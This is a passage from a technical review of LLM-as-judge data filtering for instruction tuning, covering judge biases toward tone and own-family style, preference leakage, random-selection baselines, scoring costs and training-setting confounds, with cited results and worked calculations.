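| | Correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 95.0 | 53.2 |
| Hedged | 47.8 | 12.8 |

Correctness raised the acceptance rate by 41.8 points for plain answers and 35.0 for hedged ones, an average of 38.4. Plain wording raised it by 47.2 points for correct answers and 40.4 for wrong ones, an average of 43.8. Wording therefore had 1.14 times as large an average effect on this judge's acceptance rate as correctness did.

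In general, let $s$ be the average score in each cell, with the first subscript for correct ($C$) or wrong ($W$) and the second for plain ($P$) or hedged ($H$). The values of correctness and of tone are

$$V_{\text{correct}} = \tfrac12\big[(s_{CP}-s_{WP})+(s_{CH}-s_{WH})\big],$$

$$V_{\text{tone}} = \tfrac12\big[(s_{CP}-s_{CH})+(s_{WP}-s_{WH})\big].$$

Subtracting the second from the first leaves $s_{CH}-s_{WP}$. Tone therefore outweighs correctness exactly when plain wrong answers score higher on average than hedged correct ones, as they did here (53.2 against 47.8). The same calculation works for scores from 1 to 5. Ideally, a developer would write all four versions for each question, because the correct and wrong answers in this study belonged to different questions, which may not have been equally hard.

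GPT-4o accepted 92.7% of correct answers and 17.9% of incorrect ones when they were plain, and 73.7% and 11.4% when they were hedged. On average, correctness raised acceptance by 68.6 points and plain tone raised it by 12.8, a tone-to-correctness ratio of 0.19. The weight of tone therefore differs greatly between judges. It also depends on the generator. For correct answers from Microsoft's Bing chatbot, hedging lowered GPT-4o's acceptance rate less, from 88.9% to 82.3%.

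Suppose a developer used these two judges to filter a pool in which 15.6% of the answers are wrong, as in the study's GPT-4 data, and half of the correct answers and half of the wrong ones are hedged.

| | Pool | Kept by GPT-4o | Kept by Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong (%) | 15.6 | 3.2 | 7.9 |
| Hedged (%) | 50.0 | 44.1 | 32.4 |

Both filters remove most of the errors, so a developer who checked only the kept examples would see an improvement. But about 70% of the answers that Llama-3-8B rejected would be correct, and most of those would be hedged.

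A penalty for hedging can make the kept set more accurate if the generator hedges when it is likely to be wrong. If 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the correct ones were hedged, Llama-3-8B's kept set would contain 4.3% errors instead of 7.9%. But hedged answers would fall from 29% of the pool to 13% of the kept set, so the student would see few examples of how to express doubt.

An audit needs samples of both the kept and the rejected examples. Someone who doesn't know the judge's scores should mark each sampled answer as right or wrong and as hedged or unhedged. With 200 examples from each group, the difference between error rates of 10% and 20% would have a margin of error of about 7 percentage points.

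### What SOS-Bench measured

*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known argument that judges put style first. The paper modified Arena-Hard-Auto, a test in which a judge compares a model's answers to 500 questions with a baseline model's. The judge had to give separate verdicts on correctness, completeness, safety, style and conciseness, as well as an overall verdict. The prompt did not specify how much each criterion should count towards the overall verdict.

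Feuer and colleagues then correlated the models' scores on each criterion with their overall scores, averaging over four judges. The correlation was 0.999 for style, 0.963 for completeness, 0.881 for correctness, 0.727 for safety and 0.114 for conciseness. Because these correlations compare whole models, they don't establish that style drives the overall scores. Better models may be both more correct and better written, and a judge that already prefers an answer may rate its style higher as a result. The high correlation for correctness also complicates the claim that judges disregard it.

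In their second experiment, they edited a strong student model's answers directly and measured how much of its score it lost after each edit, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

| Edit | Score lost (%) |
|---|---|
| Repetitive, bland wording | 8 |
| One important fact made wrong | 13 |
| Compressed as far as possible | 63 |
| Sarcastic, irritating tone | 96 |

This is stronger evidence, since the researchers chose what to change. But the edits differ in size, because the factual edit altered one claim in an answer that might contain dozens, while sarcasm ran through the whole text. The result shows that an error can lower an answer's rating only slightly, but it doesn't measure the effect of style in general.

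SOS-Bench is a collection of 19 existing tests of knowledge, instruction-following and safety, with 152,380 questions that have known answers. Feuer and colleagues report that judges' preferences don't correlate with these measures. They did find some correlation when they compared eight leading models on other tests. Arena-Hard had a correlation of 0.40 with HELM and 0.51 with LiveBench, two collections of tests with known answers. HELM and LiveBench had a correlation of 0.94 with each other. With only eight models, even a correlation of 0.51 could be due to chance. Chatbot Arena's human votes had somewhat higher correlations with HELM and LiveBench, at 0.68 and 0.65.

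The correlations between models are of little use for studying filtering, because a filter compares examples within one pool. The edits are more useful. A developer can take correct responses from the pool, change a fact in some and the tone of others, and have the filter judge score each version separately. The developer should then consider the results alongside what the pool contains. A strong penalty for sarcasm hardly affects selection if no response is sarcastic, but even a slight preference for tidy formatting could matter in a pool that mixes Dolly's human-written answers with ChatGPT's.

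### From the judge to the student

A student model can learn polish without learning facts, as Gudibande and colleagues found in 2023 with models trained to imitate ChatGPT. Feuer and colleagues provided later evidence in SOS-Bench. They took students tuned on three large datasets and measured each one before and after a second stage, direct preference optimisation, which trains a model to make preferred responses more likely than rejected ones. The preferences came from GPT-4's scores in the UltraFeedback dataset.

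| Training data | Knowledge | Instruction-following | Safety | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TÜLU mix, 330,000 examples | 25.5 | 43.8 | 50.6 | 4.3 |
| with preference training | 24.5 | 44.5 | 51.0 | 12.4 |
| Magpie, 450,000 examples | 23.6 | 36.6 | 43.9 | 18.0 |
| with preference training | 21.8 | 38.5 | 48.9 | 40.8 |
| UltraChat, 200,000 examples | 23.2 | 41.4 | 47.9 | 9.2 |
| with preference training | 21.4 | 39.4 | 48.5 | 13.8 |

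Before preference training, the TÜLU student beat the Magpie student on all three kinds of test with known answers, yet its Arena-Hard score was less than a quarter as high. A developer who chose between the datasets by the judge's verdict would have picked Magpie, despite its student's worse results on those tests. Preference training then raised every Arena-Hard score and lowered every knowledge score by one to two points. This drop came from preference training rather than filtering, but the signal is similar because the student was trained on a GPT-4 judge's preferences.

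Across a wider range of public models, dataset size and prompt variety predicted SOS-Bench results better than the curation method. Models tuned on data for one skill usually did worse than those tuned on broad data, even on that skill. A model tuned on 400,000 maths examples from MetaMath averaged 3.3 on the maths tests, compared with 13.8 for Meta's general-purpose Llama 3 Instruct. However, a model tuned on another maths dataset, Numina-CoT, reached 13.0. The models differed in many ways besides their data, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of dataset size, but it is a reason to doubt that a small, polished selection can replace a large and varied pool.

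Confident examples could also do harm when they state facts that the student never learned in pretraining. The student can lower its loss on such an example by memorising the fact or by learning to assert something plausible of the right kind, such as a name or date. A habit of asserting plausible answers would carry over to new questions, where it would produce falsehoods. A filter that prefers plain assertions to hedged ones would make this more likely by removing examples of how to express uncertainty.

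This prediction comes from how training works, and a developer can test it. The developer first asks the pretrained model each factual question in the pool several times and separates the questions it can answer from those it can't. The developer then trains one student on confident answers to the first group, a second on confident answers to the second group, and a third on hedged answers to the second group. On new questions, the developer counts correct answers, false assertions and admissions of doubt separately, because a single accuracy score would treat the last two as the same failure.

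## Testing whether selection favours the judge's own style

A judge might favour its own combination of length, tone, layout and word choice even if it does not generally prefer long or confident answers. This self-preference, or family preference when the answers come from related models, is a bias only if the rival answers are equally good. That is hard to establish because a strong model often does write the better answer and is right to choose it.

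Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, a different team from AlpaGasus's, express the problem in one line. If $\delta$ is how much better the judge's answer is than its rival's, and $b$ is the extra credit the judge gives itself, the probability that it votes for its own answer is

$$P(\text{own answer}) = \operatorname{logistic}(\delta + b).$$

A judge that chooses its own answers 70% of the time may have a large $\delta$ and no bias, or a large bias and a $\delta$ of zero. Measuring the bias $b$ therefore requires an outside estimate of $\delta$, which can come from other judges, an answer key, or a regression that controls for quality.

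### Gold judgments and answer keys

Chen and colleagues measured self-preference as the win rate a model gave itself minus its "gold" win rate, which was set by the majority vote of three unrelated models. On 500 AlpacaEval prompts, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct preferred its own answers to Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct's 52.3% of the time. The gold rate was 54.5%, so Qwen slightly undervalued its own answers. Llama gave itself 50.0% against a gold rate of 45.5%, an excess of 4.5 points. In a check against human annotators, the gold win rates were off by up to three points, so small excesses are weak evidence of self-preference.

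The excess was 41.7 points for the smallest Qwen2.5 model, with half a billion parameters, and 2.1 for the 14-billion version. Chen and colleagues concluded that larger models have less self-preference. But a very small model may simply be unable to tell which answer is better. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, split the excess into two parts:

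$$\text{excess} = (1-a)\,h - a\,(1-m).$$

Here $a$ is how often the judge's answer is better, $h$ is how often it votes for its own answer when that answer is worse, and $m$ is how often it does so when its answer is better. A judge that picks at random has $h = m = 0.5$. If its answers are better only 8.3% of the time, its excess is 0.417, the same as the smallest Qwen model's, even though it has no self-preference.

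To correct for this, Roytburg and colleagues replaced the judge's losing answer with another model's losing answer to the same question. They measured self-preference as the difference between how often the judge votes for its own losing answers and how often it votes for other models' losing answers. They applied this method to Chen and colleagues' AlpacaEval data.

| Judge (Qwen2.5-Instruct) | Votes for its own losing answers (%) | Excess over other models' losing answers (points) |
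|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8 | −0.2 |
| 1.5B | 48.7 | −0.4 |
| 3B | 41.4 | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6 | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9 | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3 | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was indeed close to chance. The correction also reverses the trend, since the larger judges favoured their own losing answers more, although they had fewer of them.

Roytburg and colleagues reran four earlier studies this way, with 16 judges and nine datasets. Some of the datasets were maths, coding and multiple-choice tests, where an answer key shows which answer is wrong. On average, the correction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half the results lost statistical significance.

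When used as a filter, a judge that can't detect errors will keep other generators' wrong answers as readily as its own, which lets errors into the training set but doesn't favour the judge's style. The correction is imperfect because it treats all losing answers as equally bad and also subtracts any preference for features that the judge's answers share with other models' answers, such as heavy formatting.

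### Comparing judges on the same answers

Another approach keeps the answer fixed and changes the judge, so the quality of the answer cancels out. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used it to measure family preference in four open-weight model families. Judges from each family compared answers to 194 prompts in both orders, for 9,312 judgments in all. No judge was given its own answers to compare.

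The obvious measure is how much more often a judge supports its own family than other families. The corrected measure is how much more a family's own judge supports it than the other three judges do.

| Family | Support from its own judge (%) | Obvious measure (points) | Corrected measure (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 62.0 | 16.0 | 7.6 |
| Gemma 2 | 54.3 | 5.7 | 8.4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 54.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 |
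| Yi 1.5 | 49.7 | −0.4 | 7.6 |

Once the measure is corrected for answer quality, Qwen and Yi show the same preference for their own answers. The uncorrected measure makes Qwen look strongly biased and Yi look fair because Qwen wrote the best answers of the four families and Yi the worst. The corrected preference averaged 6.7 points across the four families. Slot bias probably hides some of the effect, because more than half of the verdicts flipped when the order of the answers was switched, and these were counted as ties.

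Awuni and colleagues also used regressions to test whether quality differences explained the preference. Belonging to the judge's family raised the log-odds of support by 0.270 with no controls and by 0.301 with controls for quality, length, style similarity and task type. On a subset that people had labelled, adding the human verdict raised the estimate from 0.370 to 0.382. These controls should have lowered the estimates if quality differences explained the preference.

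Each judge assigned higher probability to answers from its own model family, with an average log-probability of −0.69 per token compared with −1.38 for other families' answers. Adding this log-probability to the regression cut the family effect from 0.299 to 0.116. Familiar wording may therefore explain much of the judges' preference for their own family, although the researchers caution that the regression can't establish a cause.

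Self-preference also appears in more recent models. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, had eight models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Qwen answer 620 medical questions from doctors. Each model then ranked all eight answers with the models' names hidden. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven judges did, and all eight models favoured their own. The effect persisted when the judges had no grading criteria, and weakened slightly when the names were shown. In simulated consultations with patients, the effect was between 0.53 and 0.62 places.

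A judge may favour its own answers for reasons other than style. A model that has learned a wrong dose will give it in an answer and then mark that answer correct, while the other judges may mark it wrong. The other judges can also share an error. In either case, a filter would keep more of the judge's own answers, but the student would learn the judge's mistakes as well as its style.

Some judges favour other models' answers over their own. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested 20 models on pairs of answers that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored within a quarter of a point of each other out of 10. Each pair was shown in both orders. They counted how often a model chose its own answer both times, then subtracted how often it chose a given answer both times when neither was its own. Eight models favoured their own answers,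 nine favoured other models' and three showed no clear preference. LongCat-Flash-Chat had the largest positive score, at 30.7 points (74.1% minus 43.4%), and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the most negative, at −22.9 (19.3% minus 42.2%).

The subtraction probably doesn't remove general preferences for length or style, although Yang and colleagues argue that it does. The baseline includes each pair of answers in both roles, so it measures only how often the judge reaches a consistent verdict. If Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured long answers but wrote short ones, it would get a negative score even with no bias for or against its own answers. Still, the result is a good reason not to assume that a filter judge favours its own answers.

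### Preference leakage

These experiments test judges on answers from existing models. *Preference Leakage* tests whether a judge also favours a student model trained on the judge's answers. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama-3.3-70B each answered the same 30,000 prompts from UltraFeedback, and the researchers trained a separate student on each set of answers. They repeated this for two pretrained models, Mistral-7B and Qwen-2.5-14B. The three models that wrote the training answers then acted as judges and compared the students' answers on Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval.

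Let $W_{ij}$ be the win rate that judge $j$ gives to the student trained on generator $i$'s answers, and let $\bar W_i$ be the average of the win rates that judges $i$ and $j$ give that student. The preference leakage score is

$$\mathrm{PLS}(i,j) = \frac12\left[\frac{W_{ii}-\bar W_i}{\bar W_i}+\frac{W_{jj}-\bar W_j}{\bar W_j}\right].$$

Suppose GPT-4o prefers its own student to Gemini's in 60% of comparisons, while Gemini prefers GPT-4o's student in only 40%. The average is 50%, and GPT-4o's 60% is 20% higher than that in relative terms. Gemini's verdict on its own student is also 20% above the average, so the score is 20%. When the students are about equally good, the score roughly equals the gap in percentage points between the two judges' verdicts. Both judges see the same answers, so a difference in quality between the students can't produce a positive score by itself.

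With Mistral-7B as the student, the score was 23.6% for GPT-4o and Gemini, 16.4% for Llama and Gemini, and −0.1% for GPT-4o and Llama. With Qwen-2.5-14B, the scores were 27.9%, 21.9% and 1.7%, in the same order. The effect was large in both pairs that included Gemini and almost absent for GPT-4o and Llama, so it doesn't apply to judges and their students in general.

The researchers then varied how the generator and judge were related, using only the Mistral-7B students and the GPT-4o and Gemini pair.

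| Relation between generator and judge | Arena-Hard (%) | AlpacaEval (%) | Average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 28.7 | 18.4 | 23.6 |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, same instructions | 17.8 | 20.7 | 19.3 |
| Generator trained on the judge's answers, new instructions | 18.3 | 26.3 | 22.3 |
| Same family, same series | 10.1 | 7.6 | 8.9 |
| Same family, different series | 3.3 | 2.2 | 2.8 |

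The preference was almost as strong after an extra generation of training, but much weaker between different models in the same family. The judges in the last row were the older GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini 1.0 Pro, which may be less consistent. That would also lower the score, so the drop from 8.9% to 2.8% may not be entirely due to the more distant relation.

Style seems to account for a good part of the effect. The judges could not reliably recognise their own students' answers, but a small trained classifier identified which of the three students wrote an answer 82.4% of the time. When another model rewrote the answers to remove their style, the score for GPT-4o and Gemini fell from 17.5% to 9.0%. Removing the formatting instead lowered it to 9.8%. The effect was weakest on questions with definite answers, such as maths, and strongest in the smallest students, which may learn mainly the features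 that recur in every example. Mixing in other data reduced the effect in proportion, with no safe threshold.

Preference leakage resembles what a filter might do, but here the related model wrote the training answers and a judge graded the trained student. A filter judge only grades the examples before training. In one experiment closer to filtering, GPT-4o and Gemini only chose the better of two existing UltraFeedback responses, and the students learned from those choices through direct preference optimisation. The leakage score was 5.2%, against 23.6% when the models wrote the answers, so choosing seems to cause much less leakage than writing. It may even have caused none, because a condition without training, in which the student only saw four examples in its prompt, scored −2.7%, so scores of a few per cent could be noise.

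### A study that found no effect

DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, in *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (October 2026), looked for both kinds of family effect while building a coach for dental hygiene students. They tuned Granite-4.1-8B and Qwen3-8B on training data written by Claude Sonnet 5, and five judges scored the tuned models' responses on seven measures.

The first test was whether the Qwen and Granite judges favoured the student from their own family more than Gemma, an unrelated judge, did. None of the 14 comparisons showed a significant effect in that direction. The only significant difference was on correctness, where the Qwen judge favoured the Granite student more than Gemma did.

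In a second test, DeShong and colleagues checked whether Claude Sonnet 5.5 favoured students trained on Claude's writing. If it did, the gap between its scores and those of GPT-6.1 Sol should have widened as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. For correctness, the gap widened by 0.109 for the Qwen student but narrowed by 0.053 for the Granite student, on a scale from 0 to 1. No measure changed in the predicted direction for both students, so the test gave no support for such a preference.

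This counter-evidence is weaker than it first appears. Claude wrote all the training data at every size, and 1,000 examples may be enough to teach its style. A preference already present at that point would stay constant as the data grew, so the test would not detect it. The judges also scored responses one at a time, on a clinical task, whereas *Preference Leakage* used direct comparisons of open-ended answers. But a filter usually scores examples one at a time too, so the null result may be more relevant to filtering than the large scores. No dental expert graded the responses, so it is unclear which judge was most accurate.

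### What students take from their data

Even if a filter judge favours its own style, this matters only if the student learns that style from the selected examples. In *LLM See, LLM Do*, Shimabucoro, Ruder and colleagues (2024) tested whether students pick up traits from the model that writes their training data. They had LLaMA-2-7B and Mixtral-8x7B answer the 52,000 Alpaca prompts, then trained students on the answers. Training on another model's answers changed some students a lot, in some cases more than doubling their average answer length. But the students didn't always become more like the model that wrote their data. Some became less socially biased after training on answers from a more biased model.

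When used as judges, students also showed some of the generator's preferences. After training on LLaMA's answers, Mixtral chose answers from LLaMA-based models 4.4 points more often. After training on Mixtral's answers, LLaMA chose answers from Mixtral-based models 2.3 points more often. The student's pretrained model still influenced its verdicts more than the new data did.

In the part of the study closest to filtering, five models answered each prompt, and the researchers kept the answer that scored highest on a chosen property. The table compares students trained on these answers with students trained on answers picked at random from the same five. Lexical diversity is a standard measure of how varied the vocabulary is. The last property is the expected worst-case toxicity of the student's output.

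| Property selected for | Student | Before training | Random choice | Selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length (tokens) | LLaMA-2-7B | 196 | 344 | 326 |
| Length (tokens) | Mixtral-8x7B | 148 | 303 | 321 |
| Lexical diversity | LLaMA-2-7B | 56.4 | 53.8 | 60.9 |
| Lexical diversity | Mixtral-8x7B | 55.5 | 55.9 | 64.2 |
| Low toxicity | LLaMA-2-7B | 71.7 | 70.5 | 42.7 |
| Low toxicity | Mixtral-8x7B | 65.2 | 72.6 | 42.5 |

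Compared with random selection, selecting for a property moved the student towards it in five of the six cases. The exception was length in LLaMA-2-7B, where random selection produced longer answers. Shimabucoro and colleagues selected with explicit measures instead of a judge, but the student is trained only on the selected text, so if a judge consistently favoured a measurable feature of its own style, the student should move towards that feature too.

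A scorer trained on a judge's verdicts can also inherit the judge's preferences. In *Assistant-Guided Mitigation of Teacher Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025; not the Deita team) trained Mistral-7B to judge answers, using verdicts and explanations from either GPT-4 or GPT-3.5. They tested both versions on pairs in which GPT-4 had written the worse answer, which was designed to mislead. The version trained on GPT-4's verdicts chose correctly in 18.2% of pairs, and the version trained on GPT-3.5's in 26.9%. On ordinary answers, however, the GPT-4 version agreed slightly better with people. Both versions did far worse than chance on the test pairs because the bad answers were misleading, so only the difference between them suggests an inherited preference.

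Deita's quality scorer may have a similar problem, since it was trained on ChatGPT's scores for ChatGPT's own rewrites. If the rewrites usually scored higher than the originals, the scorer could have learned to favour text that sounds like ChatGPT, whether or not the rewriting improved it, but nobody has tested this.

### When a filter can import the preference

A filter can favour the judge's own model family only if the pool has responses from more than one family. The pool in the original AlpaGasus experiment had only one, because text-davinci-003 wrote every response in Alpaca. ChatGPT, the judge, could still favour the responses that sounded most like its own. Deita's stronger pool also offered little choice among families, because ChatGPT wrote nearly all of its responses. UltraFeedback has responses from 17 models, which gives a judge much more opportunity to favour its own family.

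In a mixed pool, a stricter filter amplifies a small preference for one generator, just as it amplifies a preference for length. Suppose two generators are equally good and equally common, but the judge scores one of them 0.2 standard deviations too high. If scores are normally distributed, that generator supplies 54% of the selected examples when the filter keeps half the pool, 59% when it keeps a tenth and 63% when it keeps a hundredth.

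When all the responses come from one generator, a developer can test for a style preference with the predictability measure from *Who Judges Matters*. The developer computes each response's average log-probability under the filter judge and subtracts its average log-probability under an unrelated model. If the difference is larger for kept responses than for rejected responses of similar length and correctness, the judge is selecting text that is especially predictable to it. This test requires the judge's token probabilities, which many commercial models do not provide.

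### A worked example with three generators

The most direct test is to measure how much of a filtered set came from each generator, but none of these studies did this. The numbers below are invented to show how the test would work.

Models A, B and C each answer the same 1,000 prompts with known answers. A is right on 800, and B and C are right on 600 each. A and B serve as filter judges, and each keeps 1,000 of the 3,000 responses. The two judges have the same self-preference, since each keeps 50% of its own correct answers but 40% of the other models' correct answers, and 20% of its own wrong answers but 10% of the other models' wrong answers.

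To match on correctness, the developer looks only at the prompts that all three models answered correctly. Suppose there are 400 such prompts, and the judges keep the same percentages of the answers.

| Set of responses | From A (%) | From B (%) | From C (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 33.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Kept by judge A, all prompts | 44.0 | 28.0 | 28.0 |
| Kept by judge B, all prompts | 34.0 | 38.0 | 28.0 |
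| Kept by judge A, matched prompts | 38.5 | 30.8 | 30.8 |
| Kept by judge B, matched prompts | 30.8 | 38.5 | 30.8 |

Before matching, judge A looks far more biased than judge B. A's own share is 16 points above the average of the other two, compared with 7 points for B. This is because A writes more correct answers, which both judges tend to keep. After matching, each judge's own share is 7.7 points above the others.

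Comparing the two judges on the same generator doesn't require an answer key. A's and B's shares are each 10 points higher under their own judge than under the other. Judge A keeps 100 more of A's responses than judge B does, and according to the answer key, 80 of these are correct and 20 are wrong.

As with hedged answers, checking the accuracy of the kept sets would not reveal the problem. Only 12% of the answers judge A selected and 14% of those judge B selected are wrong, compared with a third of the pool.

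Real results would be harder to interpret, because correct answers can still differ in clarity or completeness. If both judges kept more of A's answers on the matched prompts, A's answers might be better, or both judges might prefer A's style. Human ratings would help to tell which. In a pool made by merging datasets, each generator has usually answered different prompts, so the developer needs to have every generator answer a common sample before running the test. An unrelated model can also rewrite the matched answers in one plain style for the judges to score again. If the gap between the judges closes and the answers are still correct, the gap came from style.

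## Checking whether the selection helped

When developers claim that a filter selected better data, they mean that a student trained on the selected examples is better than some other student. The strength of the claim depends on which other student they chose and how they trained both.

### The comparisons a claim needs

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) shows how comparing a filtered set only with the full data can mislead. The researchers scored 62,562 reasoning examples for how well structured the reasoning was. A student trained on the top quarter averaged 69.5, the same as one trained on all the examples, but a student trained on a random quarter averaged 69.0. The filter's gain over random selection was therefore 0.5 points, while the researchers had predicted more than 2. Smaller sets had seemed better in their earlier results because the sets came from different collections.

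One random subset is not enough, because random subsets differ from each other and so do repeated training runs. If $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the true difference between two methods, a developer who wants an 80% chance of detecting it needs about

$$n = \frac{2\,(1.96+0.84)^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

runs of each method. With a standard deviation of 0.8 points, detecting a one-point difference takes ten runs of each.

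Comparison with a student trained on the full pool shows whether discarding data did harm, but the full-pool student usually gets more training too. With three passes over the data and 128 examples per update, a student gets about 24 updates from 1,000 examples and 1,220 from all of Alpaca. Jia and colleagues avoided this by fixing the number of updates. Subsets of equal size get the same number of updates but not the same number of tokens. For that reason, *OnceSelect* (2026), which selects training data about images, includes a student trained on the examples with the longest text. It also keeps the starting model, optimiser, settings and random seed the same for every method.

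### Random subsets of very large pools

The best-known negative result comes from Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale: Random Selection is Almost All You Need*. They used two large pools, OpenHermes 2.5 (about a million examples) and WildChat (440,000 English conversations between users and ChatGPT). They selected 10,000 or 50,000 examples, trained Qwen2-7B and Llama-3-8B on them, and tested the resulting models on reasoning, maths, coding, knowledge and instruction following (IFEval). For the random baseline, they drew five separate samples.

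Two of the six methods, LESS and IFD, appeared earlier. SelectIT has a model rate each example from 1 to 5 under several prompts and combines the probabilities the model gives each score. Cross-entropy selects the examples with the highest total loss, DiverseEvol adds examples unlike those already chosen, and ZIP selects sets with little repetition, measured by how well they compress. The table shows average scores for 10,000 examples.

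| Selection | OpenHermes, Qwen2 | OpenHermes, Llama-3 | WildChat, Qwen2 | WildChat, Llama-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average | 58.1 | 53.0 | 59.2 | 53.4 |
| Random, range | 57.0–59.3 | 51.6–54.0 | 58.5–59.6 | 52.8–54.4 |
| LESS | 55.5 | 50.8 | 53.8 | 53.5 |
| IFD | 55.1 | 48.7 | 57.4 | 53.1 |
| SelectIT | 58.0 | 51.8 | 58.7 | 51.2 |
| Cross-entropy | 54.0 | 47.6 | 60.4 | 54.1 |
| DiverseEvol | 59.6 | 53.5 | 59.7 | 52.1 |
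| ZIP | 58.8 | 52.9 | 60.5 | 54.6 |
| Full pool | 59.7 | 57.2 | 61.7 | 54.6 |

No method was consistently more than one point above random selection. ZIP came closest, leading by 1.3 and 1.2 points on WildChat, but had almost no advantage on OpenHermes. The results were just as uneven with 50,000 examples, where DiverseEvol beat the random average by 2.5 points with Qwen2 on OpenHermes but fell 1.4 points below it with Llama-3 on WildChat.

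Random selection was about as good as the other ways of choosing a small subset, but the full pool beat the random average in all four columns, by 1.2 to 4.2 points.

The study can rule out large, reliable gains but not small ones. It reports one result per method, and the random draws varied enough that a single student would need to lead by roughly 1.5 to 2.8 points to stand out from them. Xia and colleagues also ran a significance test, and no p-value was below 0.30. But the test compared raw scores across tasks, which differed far more than the methods did, so it could easily have missed a real effect. Some methods were also used outside their intended purpose. LESS selects data for a known task, but here its target was a random sample of the pool.

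SelectIT is the only method in the study that prompts a model to rate the data. Its judge was the model about to be trained, plus a smaller model from the same family for Qwen2. SelectIT scored below the average for random selection in all four columns. Xia and colleagues left out AlpaGasus and Deita because scoring such large pools with an outside model would cost too much. Their results are therefore evidence against having a 7- or 8-billion-parameter model rate its own training data, but not against filtering with a strong judge.

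### A direct test of AlpaGasus and Deita

In *Chasing Random*, Diddee and Ippolito (2024) compared AlpaGasus, using GPT-3.5 as the prompted judge, against Deita's trained scorer, IFD and choosing the longest responses. The data pools were Alpaca, Dolly, 196,000 Evol-Instruct examples and an 88,000-example sample of FLAN. They selected 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 examples, trained LLaMA-7B on them, and drew three random subsets for each condition.

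On length-controlled AlpacaEval, Deita was the only method that beat random selection in every condition, though its lead shrank by nearly 15% when the number of examples rose from 5,000 to 10,000. The prompted judge did not beat random selection consistently. Results at one size also did not reliably predict results at another. On Dolly, IFD was the best method with 5,000 examples and the worst with 10,000. Some of these reversals may be noise, because with only 300 evaluation prompts, a win rate has a margin of error of nearly 6 points.

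Whether selection appeared to help also depended on the test. Random selection did worst on MMLU but was competitive on an average of several fixed-answer tests. A student's AlpacaEval win rate had little relation to its IFEval score, and with more data the two began to move in opposite directions. On LLMBar, which tests whether a model can tell which of two responses follows an instruction, the students trained on full pools always did best.

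Diddee and Ippolito also drew random samples from the examples that no method had selected. Students trained on these examples usually did worse than all the others. The methods therefore identify useful examples, but an ordinary random subset seems to contain enough of them.

### What scoring costs

A filter has to score the whole pool, even if it keeps only a few examples. Diddee and Ippolito estimated the cost in dollars, using API prices for GPT-3.5 and the rental price of eight GPUs for everything else.

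| Pool | GPT-3.5 scores | Deita | IFD | Training on the full pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolly | 3.70 | 9.98 | 32.07 | 5.20 |
| Alpaca | 12.66 | 33.80 | 111.15 | 15.60 |
| FLAN sample | 21.46 | 57.20 | 188.20 | 28.60 |
| Evol-Instruct | 50.00 | 130.00 | 427.00 | 216.00 |

In all four pools, scoring with IFD cost more than training on the full pool, and scoring with Deita cost more in three. Scoring with the prompted judge always cost less than full training, but the saving could be negligible after adding the cost of training on the selected data. Scoring Alpaca for $12.66 and then training on the 17.75% that AlpaGasus kept would cost about $15.43, only 17 cents less than training on all of it.

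The scores can pay for themselves if a developer trains several students on the same selection. If scoring costs $s$, training on the full pool costs $t$, and the filter keeps a fraction $f$, selection saves money once the number of students $m$ satisfies

$$m > \frac{s}{t\,(1-f)}.$$

For a tenth of Alpaca, that means one student with GPT-3.5 scores, three with Deita and eight with IFD. This calculation only compares filtering with training on the full pool. Random selection requires no scoring, so a filter is worth using over it only if it produces a better student.

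These figures also depend on the implementation. *Superfiltering* showed that computing IFD with GPT-2 took minutes, but Xia and colleagues needed about a week to select 50,000 examples with ZIP. They gave up on a method called NUGGETS because it would have taken more than 2,000 hours on 40 GPUs.

Yin and Rush (2024), in *Compute-Constrained Data Selection*, counted selection and training against one compute budget, so computation used to score examples could not be used to train on more of them. They trained more than 600 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters and found that selection by perplexity or gradients was almost never the best use of the computation. Methods that need little computation, such as matching words between the pool and examples of the target task, usually did better. Their fitted curves suggest that perplexity is worth using only when the model being trained is about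 five times the size of the selecting model, and gradients only when it is about ten times the size.

They did not test prompted judges, but the same accounting gives a rough estimate. Training the student on an example takes about three times as much computation as having it read the example, so three training passes over the pool take about as much as nine readings of it. A judge ten times the student's size uses ten times as much computation per reading, so having it read the pool once would take more computation than training the student on all of it, even before counting the rating prompt and any explanation the judge writes.

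### How training settings can reverse a ranking

After choosing fair baselines, researchers still have to choose training settings. *Call for Rigor in Reporting Quality of Instruction Tuning Data* (Moon, Seo and Lim, 2025) lists ten studies that trained Llama-2-7B on about 1,000 general examples. They used 3 to 15 passes over the data (seven of them used 3), batch sizes from 8 to 128, and learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.00005. With these settings, the same amount of data produces anywhere from about 24 to 375 updates. For Mistral-7B, the highest learning rate was 25 times the lowest.

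Moon and colleagues then compared LIMA with the 1,000 longest Alpaca responses under 16 combinations of training settings, using two values each for the learning rate, its schedule, the batch size and the number of passes over the data. GPT-4o judged the students on three sets of prompts. For Llama-2-7B, they list five combinations in which the Alpaca student did better and two in which the LIMA student did. A researcher could therefore report either dataset as better by changing only the training settings.

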